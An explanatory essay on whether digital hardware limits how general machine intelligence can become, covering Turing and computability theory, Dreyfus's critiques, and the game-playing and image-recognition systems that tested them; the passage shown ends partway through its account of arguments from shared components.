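# Whether digital hardware limits how general machine intelligence can become

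## What the question asks

Digital computers work by switching among a finite number of distinct states. The question is whether anything about this kind of hardware prevents it from supporting intelligence as general as a person's. Computers have beaten the best human players at chess and can match people at recognising what is in a photograph, and some people infer from this that the hardware imposes no such limit. Others reply that playing chess and recognising photographs are bounded tasks, and that success on them cannot settle a question about every task.

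The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the question its modern form. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He asked whether any imaginable digital computer would do well at the game, not whether the computers of his day would. He then asked, more exactly, whether one particular computer could play it satisfactorily if given adequate storage, enough speed and an appropriate program. A machine can fail because its hardware, which determines its storage and speed, is inadequate or because nobody has written the right program for it. Much of the argument about machine intelligence depends on telling these two causes apart.

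### General intelligence and narrow systems

"Digital" is easy to define: digital hardware is any physical machine that computes by moving among a finite set of distinct states, such as a processor or a graphics chip. "General intelligence" is harder. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had offered and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula. An agent π is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment μ is any computable task that hands out rewards. The agent's universal intelligence is

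Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments carry more weight than complicated ones. Ten extra bits of description cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

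Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does terribly on this measure. It earns a very high reward in the one environment that is chess, but chess has a small weight in the sum and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations, picks the best-looking action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. That may look perverse, since the trivial learner would lose every game of chess the two played. But change the rules of chess and Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers stepped in. Deep Blue is a narrow system: people built it for one bounded task. (The AI researcher François Chollet draws a related line between skill at a task and the ability to acquire new skills.)

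*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, as a basis for the weights. A more basic difficulty is that no program can compute K(μ) for every environment, so the score is incomputable and any real test has to approximate it. The agent with the highest score, a theoretical learner that Hutter named AIXI, is incomputable too.

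In the most demanding sense of "general", digital machines face a limit, because none of them can be AIXI. This is little cause for worry, since as far as anyone knows, people cannot be AIXI either. Legg and Hutter point out that a proof that feasible machines cannot score above some ceiling, together with evidence that people do, would be more troubling. It would show that human thought has some incomputable ingredient of practical use. They knew of no such ceiling for machines.

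The human standard is therefore more useful for the question about hardware. On this definition, general intelligence is the ability to learn and perform, at human level or above, the wide and open-ended range of cognitive tasks that people can. The words "learn" and "open-ended" matter because a machine might do well on intelligence tests without being generally capable. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski once proposed that an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at all the established tests of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter objected that a machine might be just a collection of special-purpose routines for tasks such as number sequences, shape puzzles and verbal analogies. It could get a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything else. One definition in Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) rules out such a machine by requiring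 a system that can acquire an "extremely wide range" of knowledge and skills on its own.

Definitions of intelligence also differ on whether to consider the time and other resources a machine needs. Legg and Hutter leave these out. They would call a machine intelligent even if it answered every question from an enormous look-up table, because it works. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Pei Wang's 2019 definition of intelligence as the capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The look-up table hardly qualifies under that definition. The difference matters for hardware because a machine that could do everything in principle but needed a billion years for each answer might meet Legg and Hutter's definition but would be useless in practice.

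All of these definitions describe what a system can do. Whether it is conscious, or understands anything, is a separate question. The best-known argument on that question is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering written questions in Chinese, so well that people outside take him for a fluent speaker. Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. He accepts that the answers could be as good as a fluent speaker's, so his argument sets no limit on what a machine can do. Legg and Hutter add that if understanding measurably affects performance, a measure of performance will reflect it anyway.

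### One machine, any program

Turing's own example of a digital machine is a wheel with three positions. Once a second it clicks round to the next position, unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights in one of the three. A small table describes everything it does:

| Position now | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
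| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

No machine is strictly discrete. A wheel passes through every angle between one position and the next, and the voltage in a chip passes through every value between "off" and "on". But the wheel's positions and the chip's two states are far enough apart that nobody could mistake one for another, and for most purposes we can ignore what lies between them.

A laptop can do what the wheel does if it stores the table in its memory and runs a short program that finds the row for the current position, checks the lever and reads off the next position. Given the table for a lift or a ticket barrier instead, the same laptop can do what those machines do without rewiring. Programs that let a phone play games written for a 1980s console work on the same principle, imitating the console's chip one instruction at a time.

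Turing called machines with this property universal. He had worked out the theory in 1936, using an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has an unlimited paper tape divided into squares and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The scanner is always in one of a finite number of internal states. At each step, its state and the symbol it reads determine what the machine writes, which way the tape moves and which state comes next. An ordinary Turing machine does one job, but a universal Turing machine can do another machine's job by following a description of that machine, written on its tape as a list of instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the universal machine as a "bare-bones logical model of almost every modern electronic digital computer".

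Digital computers differ in speed and memory, but not in what they can compute. An old desktop can work out anything a supercomputer can, given enough storage and time. If any digital machine could run a program with general intelligence, then in principle so could all the others, however slowly. Turing wrote that this holds "considerations of speed apart", which is a large exception, because a machine that took far too long to react to a falling vase could not match a person in practice.

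### The Church-Turing thesis

Universality describes only how digital machines compare with one another. For the full range of what they can compute, people usually turn to the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in the 1930s.

The Church-Turing thesis claims that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. A method is effective in this sense if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, reaches its result in a finite number of steps, and could in principle be carried out by a person with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. Long division is an effective method, and so is checking a logical formula by writing out a table of every combination of true and false.

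The main evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is that Church, Turing and others tried to define an effective method precisely in very different ways, and all their definitions picked out exactly the same set of mathematical functions. Few people doubt the thesis, but there is disagreement about whether it can be proved. Turing did not think it could, and wrote of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". Saul Kripke and some other logicians have since argued that a proof is possible.

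The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a human clerk could compute by following fixed rules, given unlimited time and paper. When Turing wrote about "computers" in 1936, he meant people who did such arithmetic for a living. In 1980 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, took the thesis instead as a statement about the most general machine there could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is a fallacy. The definitions of computability that turned out to be equivalent all describe what a person can work out by rote, so their agreement is not evidence about what other machines, or natural objects, might do. The physical Church-Turing thesis is a different claim, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system as closely as anyone wants. Whether it is true depends on the laws of physics and remains an open question. The 1936 thesis alone does not imply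 that a computer could do whatever a brain does.

### Barriers in the hardware and limits in the method

People who think digital hardware cannot support general intelligence may have any of three distinct barriers in mind, and "fundamental" means something different for each.

A computability limit is a task that no digital machine can perform, however much time and memory it has. One example is determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Programmers use checkers that do this for many programs, but no checker can do it for all of them. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite of the verdict. The program would loop forever if the verdict was "finishes" and stop if the verdict was "runs forever", so either verdict would be wrong.

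No digital machine can work out, for every program, whether that program ever stops. This limit, known as the halting problem, is fundamental in the strongest sense because it follows from logic and from what a digital machine is, so no future chip will get round it. It applies to Turing machines and their equivalents, but not to every machine that anyone can describe. Logicians have imagined an accelerating Turing machine, though nobody knows how to build one. Each step would take half as long as the one before, so the machine would get through infinitely many steps in a finite time and could find out whether any ordinary program ever stops.

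A task hits a tractability limit when a machine can compute it, but only with time or memory that grows too fast as the task gets bigger. Suppose a couple want to invite as many of their 60 acquaintances as they can to a wedding, without inviting any two who are feuding. A computer could try every possible guest list. There are about 10^18 of them, so checking a billion a second would take about 37 years. With 70 acquaintances, it would take more than 37,000 years. A computer twice as fast would let the couple consider only one more person in the same time.

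Here "fundamental" refers to how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, which better hardware does not change. This is a weaker sense than the logical one. In many real cases, cleverer methods do much better than trying every list. Computer scientists generally assume that no method stays fast on every large case of problems like this one, but nobody has proved it. The couple can also settle for a guest list that is nearly the longest possible.

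A resource limit comes from the energy, memory, materials or money needed to build and run a machine. A phone may run out of memory while editing a long film that a desktop computer handles easily. Such limits can change greatly over time. The Manchester computer that Turing had in mind in 1950 could store about 165,000 bits. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion, roughly 6,000 times as many, to do reasonably well at the imitation game, and today a cheap phone has far more than that. A resource limit is fundamental only if it comes from physics rather than from current engineering or budgets. To count against digital hardware in general, it would also have to apply to every digital machine that anyone could build.

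Unlike all of these, a method limit comes from the program, the training data or the architecture (the way the designers have organised the program's parts) rather than from the hardware. For example, an email filter trained only on English messages might let through every fraudulent message in Finnish. Its makers could fix this by training it again on Finnish examples, using the same computer.

A machine's failure at a task is weak evidence of a hardware limit, since a bad program would explain it just as well. Trying other programs on the same hardware is the way to find out which is responsible. A proof that digital machines cannot do some task is much stronger evidence, but it may still not be enough, because a limit that also applies to people does not prevent a machine from being as general as they are. For example, nobody has shown that people can tell, for every possible program,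 whether it will stop, and people planning a large wedding do not compare every possible guest list.

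## What digital machines achieved in perception, pattern recognition and games

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a digital computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. By 2019 digital machines had also beaten leading players at Go and poker, and they could sort photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as a trained person. Critics had argued that tasks like these needed something digital machines lacked. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed case for this view, early enough that later results could test it.

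### Checkers and the first chess programs

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, began writing a checkers program in the early 1950s. It searched a tree of possible moves and replies, scored the positions at the ends of the branches, and picked the move that led to the best score it could force. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had. Samuel chose the features, and the program adjusted the weights as it played.

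Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, credited a checkers program with beating a former Connecticut champion. He thought checkers suited searching ahead because captures are compulsory and pieces block one another, so a program could explore the possibilities as many as twenty moves deep.

Chess is much harder for a program. If each player has about 30 legal moves at every turn, the next four moves by each side can be played in more than 600 billion ways. In October 1960 a chess program by Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Five years later, Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess.

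### What Dreyfus claimed

A chess program that cannot follow every line of play needs heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing which moves to examine. Dreyfus argued that every known heuristic either threw away good moves or left far too many to examine. People seemed to avoid this problem. He quoted a player thinking aloud, who noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended and then worked through the moves that might win it. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out".

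Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook without the player considering any of them separately. He called this background awareness fringe consciousness, a term he based on the work of the psychologist William James. The player could hardly have checked every piece and every possible defender, because the best evidence suggested that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move.

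Dreyfus also argued that better heuristics would eventually stop helping. To evaluate a position, a program must determine which pieces are in danger. That depends on factors such as what defends them, whether a capture would allow a forced checkmate, and who is ahead. Some of these judgments depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. So a program must either cut the definition short and play crudely, or loop forever without choosing a move. A person can make the idea of danger just precise enough for the decision at hand. Once programmers reached this point, Dreyfus wrote, the limits of heuristic chess programs would be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

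Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, discussed a better chess program, MacHack, written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He admitted that it had beaten him, though he described himself as a rank amateur. In one difficult tournament position, MacHack took fifteen minutes to consider 26,000 alternatives, where a person would consider 200 at most. Dreyfus reported that it had lost all its tournament games in the past two years, which he thought was just what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers.

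Dreyfus accepted that a machine could in principle settle any chess position by counting out every possibility, but he put chess and Go among activities that were "in principle reproducible but in fact intractable". He thought that a human player who picked out the promising areas and left the counting to a machine would be a formidable opponent. He later protested, correctly, that he had never said a computer would never play chess, though few readers of his book would have expected one to become world champion.

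His claims about pattern recognition were stronger. He accepted that a digital computer could read a typed page by looking for the traits that define each letter. But people also recognise patterns that are skewed, incomplete or partly hidden. They can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its resemblance to a typical one, even if they could not list the traits that all Cézannes share. Dreyfus said that a machine would need four abilities to match this:

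- telling the essential features of a pattern from the accidental ones
- using cues that remain on the fringes of consciousness
- taking account of context
- recognising something by its likeness to a typical example

In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus's table of intelligent activities listed "None" for programs that could recognise "varied and distorted patterns". He argued that significant progress on such tasks would require an entirely different sort of computer, and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. By 1972 he argued that recognition based on a limited set of features had gone about as far as it could go.

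Dreyfus limited this claim to digital computers. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an intelligent artificial agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being.

The MIT researcher Seymour Papert wrote a scathing reply, available as Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He found "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess, and accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to think that none could. A later assessment, *AI prediction case study 2*, is kinder to Dreyfus, treating him as an intelligent outsider who correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that decent chess computers were still a long way off. Both assessments can be right, because a forecast of slow progress may come true even if the argument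 for a permanent limit is bad.

### Deep Blue and the success of counting out

Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov largely by searching through possible moves, with custom chess chips that let it examine more than 100 million positions a second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how such programs work, using as its main example Stockfish, a later open-source program far stronger than any human player.

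The program scores a position by adding up features that people have chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with its own weight. It then searches ahead, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Alpha-beta pruning greatly shortens this search without changing which move comes out best. If the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move.

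Such programs also have a practical answer to Dreyfus's circle about danger. Their scores are reliable only in "quiet" positions, where no captures or checks are pending, so the program plays out pending captures in a short extra search before scoring a position. The definition of danger remains crude, but the search corrects many of the resulting mistakes.

Dreyfus may still have been right about how people play chess. Deep Blue succeeded without zeroing in on an undefended rook, as the player in his example had. But he underestimated how far counting out moves could go with faster chips and better search. At least for chess, a problem that was "in fact intractable" in 1972 had become tractable 25 years later.

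### Recognising photographs

Computers improved at recognising images when programmers built programs that learned from examples which features to look for, instead of specifying the features themselves. Searching through legal moves, as game programs did, could not work for vision because a photograph has no moves to search.

The main test was ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images that people had labelled by hand. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an annual contest, begun in 2010, that used about 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 categories. Every team trained its program on the same images and tested it on the same set of new ones. The usual measure was top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct label is missing from the program's five best guesses. The winning entry in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%.

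AlexNet, the 2012 winner, cut this to 16.4%. It was a neural network, a program made of layers of many simple numerical units joined by connections with adjustable weights. AlexNet took in the colour values of an image's pixels. Its early layers responded to small local patterns such as edges, later layers combined these into larger patterns, and the last layer gave a probability for each of the 1,000 labels. During training, the program repeatedly adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. It ran on two graphics cards sold for video games.

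In the 1960s, a program could get an adequate set of features only from its programmer. Dreyfus quoted the researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser as saying they could barely guess how to overcome this restriction. AlexNet overcame it on ordinary digital chips. Its designers chose the layers and the training method, but nobody specified which features distinguish a leopard from a jaguar.

The "human level" that image-recognition programs later passed was one well-practised person's error rate of 5.1%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compared GoogLeNet, that year's winning program, with expert annotators who had first learned to recognise a large portion of the 1,000 categories. The annotator who scored 5.1% labelled 1,500 images, on which GoogLeNet's error rate was 6.8%. Another annotator labelled 258 images and had an error rate of about 12%, against 5.8%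 for GoogLeNet on the same images.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, slightly below the human rate of 5.1%. The difference means very little, because on 1,500 images it comes to two or three pictures, well within what chance could produce. The network's designers cautioned that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet with first beating human performance, but ResNet won that year's contest, with an error rate of 3.57%, months after the earlier network's result.

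Later results made the machines' lead on this test more convincing. In the 2014 comparison, the estimated error rate for an "optimistic" human annotator was 2.4% on a sample of 204 images. The winning program of 2017 had an error rate of 2.25% on the full test. A sample of 204 images is too small for an exact comparison, but by 2017 people had no clear advantage at this task.

These programs recognised objects in varied poses, in poor light and against cluttered backgrounds, which is a good part of what Dreyfus thought digital computers could not do. But the contest did not test everything on his list. The organisers chose the labels in advance, and a program had to pick from them even if the most interesting thing in the picture had no label. His Cézanne example involves a wider skill, since people can form new categories from a few examples and use them for purposes nobody specified beforehand.

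### How AlphaZero works

Go seemed to depend on zeroing in more than any other board game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found successful heuristics for it, so programs had to gain their knowledge of the game through learning. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players.

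DeepMind then trained AlphaGo Zero on Go entirely by self-play, without human games. AlphaZero applied a more general version of the method to Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board). AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions, a search that uses the evaluations, and self-play that produces the network's training data.

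The network receives a board position *s* and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities **p**, which indicate how promising each possible move looks. The other is a number *v* that estimates the game's result, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The network's weights, θ, start at random values, so both outputs are useless at first.

AlphaZero searches by simulating many possible continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that led to good values in earlier simulations, or that have had few visits. Favouring moves with few visits stops the search from settling too early on one idea. Promising moves collect more visits, and the program turns the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, **π**. This list is usually better than the network's original probabilities because it takes account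 of possible later moves.

**Self-play.** AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, choosing moves according to **π**. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third penalises large weights to help keep the network from fitting quirks of particular games.

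Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.2, a slight advantage, and gives one pawn move a probability of 5%. The search spends 60% of its visits on that move, but the player loses the game. The squared error in the value is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, so training lowers the estimate for similar positions. Training also raises the probability of the pawn move. The loss does not count directly against the move, because the target for the probabilities comes from the search. The next search uses the improved network, so it starts from better guesses and produces better targets, and the cycle repeats.

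Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for 700,000 training steps, with 4,096 positions in each. They generated the games on 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), digital chips designed for neural networks, and trained the network on 64 newer ones. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after eight.

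The fully trained AlphaZero then played 100 games each of chess, shogi and Go against a strong program, with one minute per move. In chess, it beat Stockfish in 28 games and drew 72. In shogi, it won 90 games against Elmo, drew two and lost eight. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The fixed time per move put Stockfish at a disadvantage, because it could not save time for difficult positions. No people played in these matches, so the claim that AlphaZero was superhuman rests on its beating programs that were already stronger than people.

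AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Silver and colleagues call this selective search "arguably" more human-like, and it resembles the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus described in human players. The resemblance is limited, though, because AlphaZero could examine almost five million positions in a minute, while Dreyfus's human player considered fewer than 100.

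*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that game-playing could be both general and strong. It was general in that the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, worked for all three games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so the network that learned chess could not play Go. People also supplied the rules, a way of encoding the board and the definition of winning for every game.

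### Unknown rules and hidden cards

AlphaZero's search needed the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learned a substitute for the rules. MuZero turned a picture of the board or an Atari video-game screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, it predicted the next hidden state and any reward. It then searched through these predictions much as AlphaZero searched through real positions.

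MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman performance at chess, shogi and Go, and achieved the best results yet on the Atari games, where researchers had struggled to make planning programs work well. It still relied partly on the games' rules, since its designers supplied the set of possible actions and a working copy of each game to practise on, which also provided the rewards.

Players in all these games can see the whole position, but poker players hide their cards and bluff. In 2019 Pluribus, a program by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It prepared a strategy by playing against copies of itself, repeatedly calculating how much better each alternative action would have done and making the better ones more likely. During real hands, it improved this strategy by searching a few moves ahead. A strong player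 must sometimes bluff with bad cards, so Pluribus varied its actions at random instead of always playing the same hand the same way. It trained on a single server with ordinary processors and used even less hardware to play.

The table brings together what each machine received and what its designers had settled before it started.

| System | Input | How it chose its output | Hardware | Human comparison | Fixed beforehand |
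|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program (1950s–60s) | Board position | Tree search with a weighted score | IBM mainframe computers | Beat a former state champion, by Dreyfus's account | Rules, features to score |
| Deep Blue (1997) | Board position | Alpha-beta search with a score designed by people | IBM supercomputer with custom chess chips | Beat the world champion | Rules, features, opening moves |
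| AlexNet (2012) | Pixels of a photograph | Network gave each label a probability | Two graphics cards | None at the time; far above the later 5.1% human error rate | 1,000 labels, labelled images |
| *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* network (2015) | Pixels of a photograph | As AlexNet, with more layers | Graphics cards | 4.94% error, against 5.1% for one trained person | 1,000 labels, labelled images |
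| AlphaGo (2016) | Board position | Tree search guided by networks | Many processors, including TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol | Rules, human game records |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Board position | Tree search guided by one network | 5,064 TPUs to train, 4 to play | No human match; beat superhuman programs | Rules, result to maximise |
| MuZero (2019) | Board position or game screen | Tree search through a learned model | TPUs | Superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, judged against programs | Possible actions, rewards, game to practise on |
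| Pluribus (2019) | Its own cards, shared cards and bets | Prepared strategy plus search | One server to train, less to play | Beat elite professionals | Rules, money to maximise |

All the hardware in the hardware column is digital. The machines of 2019 were vastly faster than those Dreyfus knew, but speed was only part of the difference. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions, because it had a better method for choosing which ones to examine.

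### Where these fields stand in 2025 and 2026

A chess program running on a phone can beat the world champion, and the strongest programs now compete against one another. Stockfish used a scoring system designed by people when it lost to AlphaZero. It has since adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions, while keeping its very fast search. The best shogi and Go programs also play far above professional level in ordinary games, although amateurs have beaten some of the Go programs by steering them into unusual positions.

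The ImageNet organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* says the contest has essentially served its purpose as a benchmark. Choosing among 1,000 fixed labels is now routine, and much research has moved on to general-purpose models that can answer questions about a picture in ordinary language.

Programs can beat professionals at the main forms of poker. People still play one another for money online, so poker sites ban the programs and work hard to catch them.

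## The argument that these successes show no hardware barrier

Many people take results like these as a sign that digital hardware does not prevent general intelligence. This inference has three versions, which differ in how much they prove. The first is that a machine's success refutes a particular claim about what digital machines cannot do. The second is that many such claims have failed, so the rest will probably fail too. The third is that general intelligence consists of abilities that digital machines already have.

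### The argument by counterexample

This version is a reply to someone who has said that a task needs more than digital hardware.

1. Somebody claims that no digital machine can do a certain task.
2. A machine does the task.
3. That machine is digital.
4. Therefore the claim is false.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If one digital machine can do something, the claim that no digital machine can do it is false.

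Some of Dreyfus's claims were definite enough to test in this way. In 1965 he divided intelligent activities into four areas. He judged the area that included recognising varied and distorted patterns "totally intractable" for digital computers, and the area that included chess and Go amenable "to only a small extent". AlexNet and its successors recognised varied patterns, Deep Blue won at chess and AlphaGo won at Go, all on digital chips. By 1967, according to Papert's reply on Daily Papert, Dreyfus was arguing that nobody could reasonably expect a digital computer to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots with digital controllers now beat some human players at ping-pong.

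People who resist a counterexample usually say that the machine did something easier than the task they had in mind, and sometimes they are right. The ImageNet programs refute Dreyfus's claim about varied and distorted patterns, but not his claim about recognising an unfamiliar Cézanne.

Dreyfus may have been right that hand-written rules would not be enough, but wrong that the remedy was a different sort of computer. A defender might also say that he was attacking programs that follow explicit rules, whereas AlexNet's skill lies in millions of numerical weights that nobody wrote. But Dreyfus made a claim about hardware too. He drew on Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had suggested that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". Shannon imagined a machine that naturally worked with patterns and vague similarities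 instead of ten-digit numbers. A neural network fits that description fairly well, yet AlexNet was a program running on graphics cards that did ordinary arithmetic.

A more recent counterexample comes from biology. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds up into a particular shape. An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, so trying them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 shapes that biologists had worked out over several decades, and it can predict the shape of a new protein within seconds. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, won a share of a Nobel Prize for this work. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) drew the lesson that "Classical Turing Machines can do much more than we previously thought". ("Classical" here means that the machine does not exploit quantum effects.)

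AlphaFold shows that digital machines can predict the shapes of proteins accurately enough for biologists to use the results. It learns which shapes are plausible instead of checking all 10^300 possibilities, so its success does not refute the claim that no digital machine could check them all.

A counterexample refutes only the claim it contradicts. A computer's victory over a Go champion disproved the claim that no computer would ever win such a match, but it left open whether a computer will ever run a hospital.

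### The argument by induction

When a machine succeeds at a task that people said it could not do, they often pick a new task. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described this pattern with some exasperation in his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. In his account, sceptics treated chess as the pinnacle of human strategy until Deep Blue won, then called Go infinitely deeper until AlphaGo won. They then asked for a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult contest for school students.

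It is reasonable to change one's mind about which tasks are hard. But after a long run of failed claims about what computers can't do, the next such claim is harder to believe, and the argument by induction relies on this.

1. People have repeatedly claimed that particular tasks are beyond digital machines.
2. Digital machines have gone on to do many of these tasks, and nobody has shown that the hardware rules out any task that people can do.
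3. The remaining tasks resemble the earlier ones in whatever matters to the hardware.
4. Therefore digital machines will probably be able to do the remaining tasks too.

Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, gave an early version. They proposed that any machine able to store and manipulate symbols has the means for general intelligence, provided it is large enough and suitably organised. They called this "an empirical generalization and not a theorem". Their evidence was a growing list of programs that could solve puzzles, schedule work, play chess, interpret pictures of scenes and handle some ordinary language. If there were limits, they wrote, "they have not yet become apparent". (They also held that only symbol-manipulating systems could be intelligent, but the argument about hardware does not need that.)

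Aaronson extrapolated from this pattern, proposing that in any game or contest with suitably objective rules, it is "only a matter of years" before AI of the current kind matches or beats the best people. He also bet a friend $100 that AI would reach the Olympiad milestone by 2026. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, report that Deep Think, a Google model, has since performed at gold-medal level. A correct prediction is better evidence than a list of successes compiled afterwards, because the compiler can leave out cases that don't fit.

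The most ambitious generalization from Go, proteins and a few other successes is Hassabis's conjecture, in his Nobel lecture, that a learning algorithm on a classical computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. Walczak's *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability* quotes him as saying on a podcast that "Nobody's found anything in the universe that's non-computable so far". Walczak complains that such debates rely heavily on unstated assumptions about the word "computable", which is a fair complaint because a task can be computable and still take far too long.

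All these inductions depend on the third premise, that the remaining tasks are like the earlier ones. Whether that is plausible depends on how people chose the earlier tasks.

If one in ten of the tasks people can do were beyond digital machines, a random sample of 30 tasks would avoid all the impossible ones only about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). Success on all 30 would therefore be good evidence that few tasks are out of reach, though not that none are. But the early tasks were not a random sample. Newell and Simon described them as "almost randomly selected", yet said in the same lecture that researchers had looked first at the easy and well-structured ones. Success on tasks chosen that way is poor evidence about the others.

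Hassabis is open about how DeepMind chooses its problems. He told Manyika that he looks for three things:

- a vast space of possible solutions, perhaps too large to search by brute force
- enough data to learn what the space looks like, or a simulator that can produce more
- a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as winning the game

Go and protein folding meet all three conditions. Choosing problems that meet them is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but a laboratory that does so would probably have a long run of successes whether or not digital machines faced a barrier on other problems.

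Aaronson's thesis has similar restrictions. The contest must have objective rules, the AI must have plenty of examples to learn from, and nobody may have designed the contest specifically to tell people from machines. He adds that objective contests "might not exhaust what we care about". One of his examples is whether an AI could compose as well as the Beatles. It might produce thousands of songs that sound like "Yesterday", but the Beatles also changed what listeners thought a good song was, and nobody knows how to score that. Tasks without an agreed score rarely appear on lists of fallen barriers, even if machines could do them.

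*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* makes a similar objection to a popular saying in AI, that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. According to the essay, nobody has ever tested the saying, and it mainly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. It therefore cannot predict which problems will be hard. An induction from the problems that researchers happened to take up cannot predict this either.

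Still, AI researchers did not choose all the tasks. Dreyfus singled out the recognition of distorted patterns because he thought digital computers could not do it, so the optimists did not select that task for being easy. Cases like this support the induction, at least for tasks with clear answers and plenty of examples.

### The argument from shared components

Optimists can avoid comparing one task with another if they can say what general intelligence is made of.

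1. General intelligence requires perception, pattern recognition and planning.
2. Digital machines can do each of these.
3. One digital machine can combine abilities that several digital machines have separately.
4. General intelligence requires nothing else.
5. Therefore a digital machine can have general intelligence.

Newell and Simon saw AI research moving in this direction. By 1975 researchers were looking for parts that many programs could share, such as ways of representing goals and plans, methods for controlling a search, and procedures for matching patterns and parsing sentences. They wrote that such parts were making it possible "to assemble large intelligent systems in a modular way".

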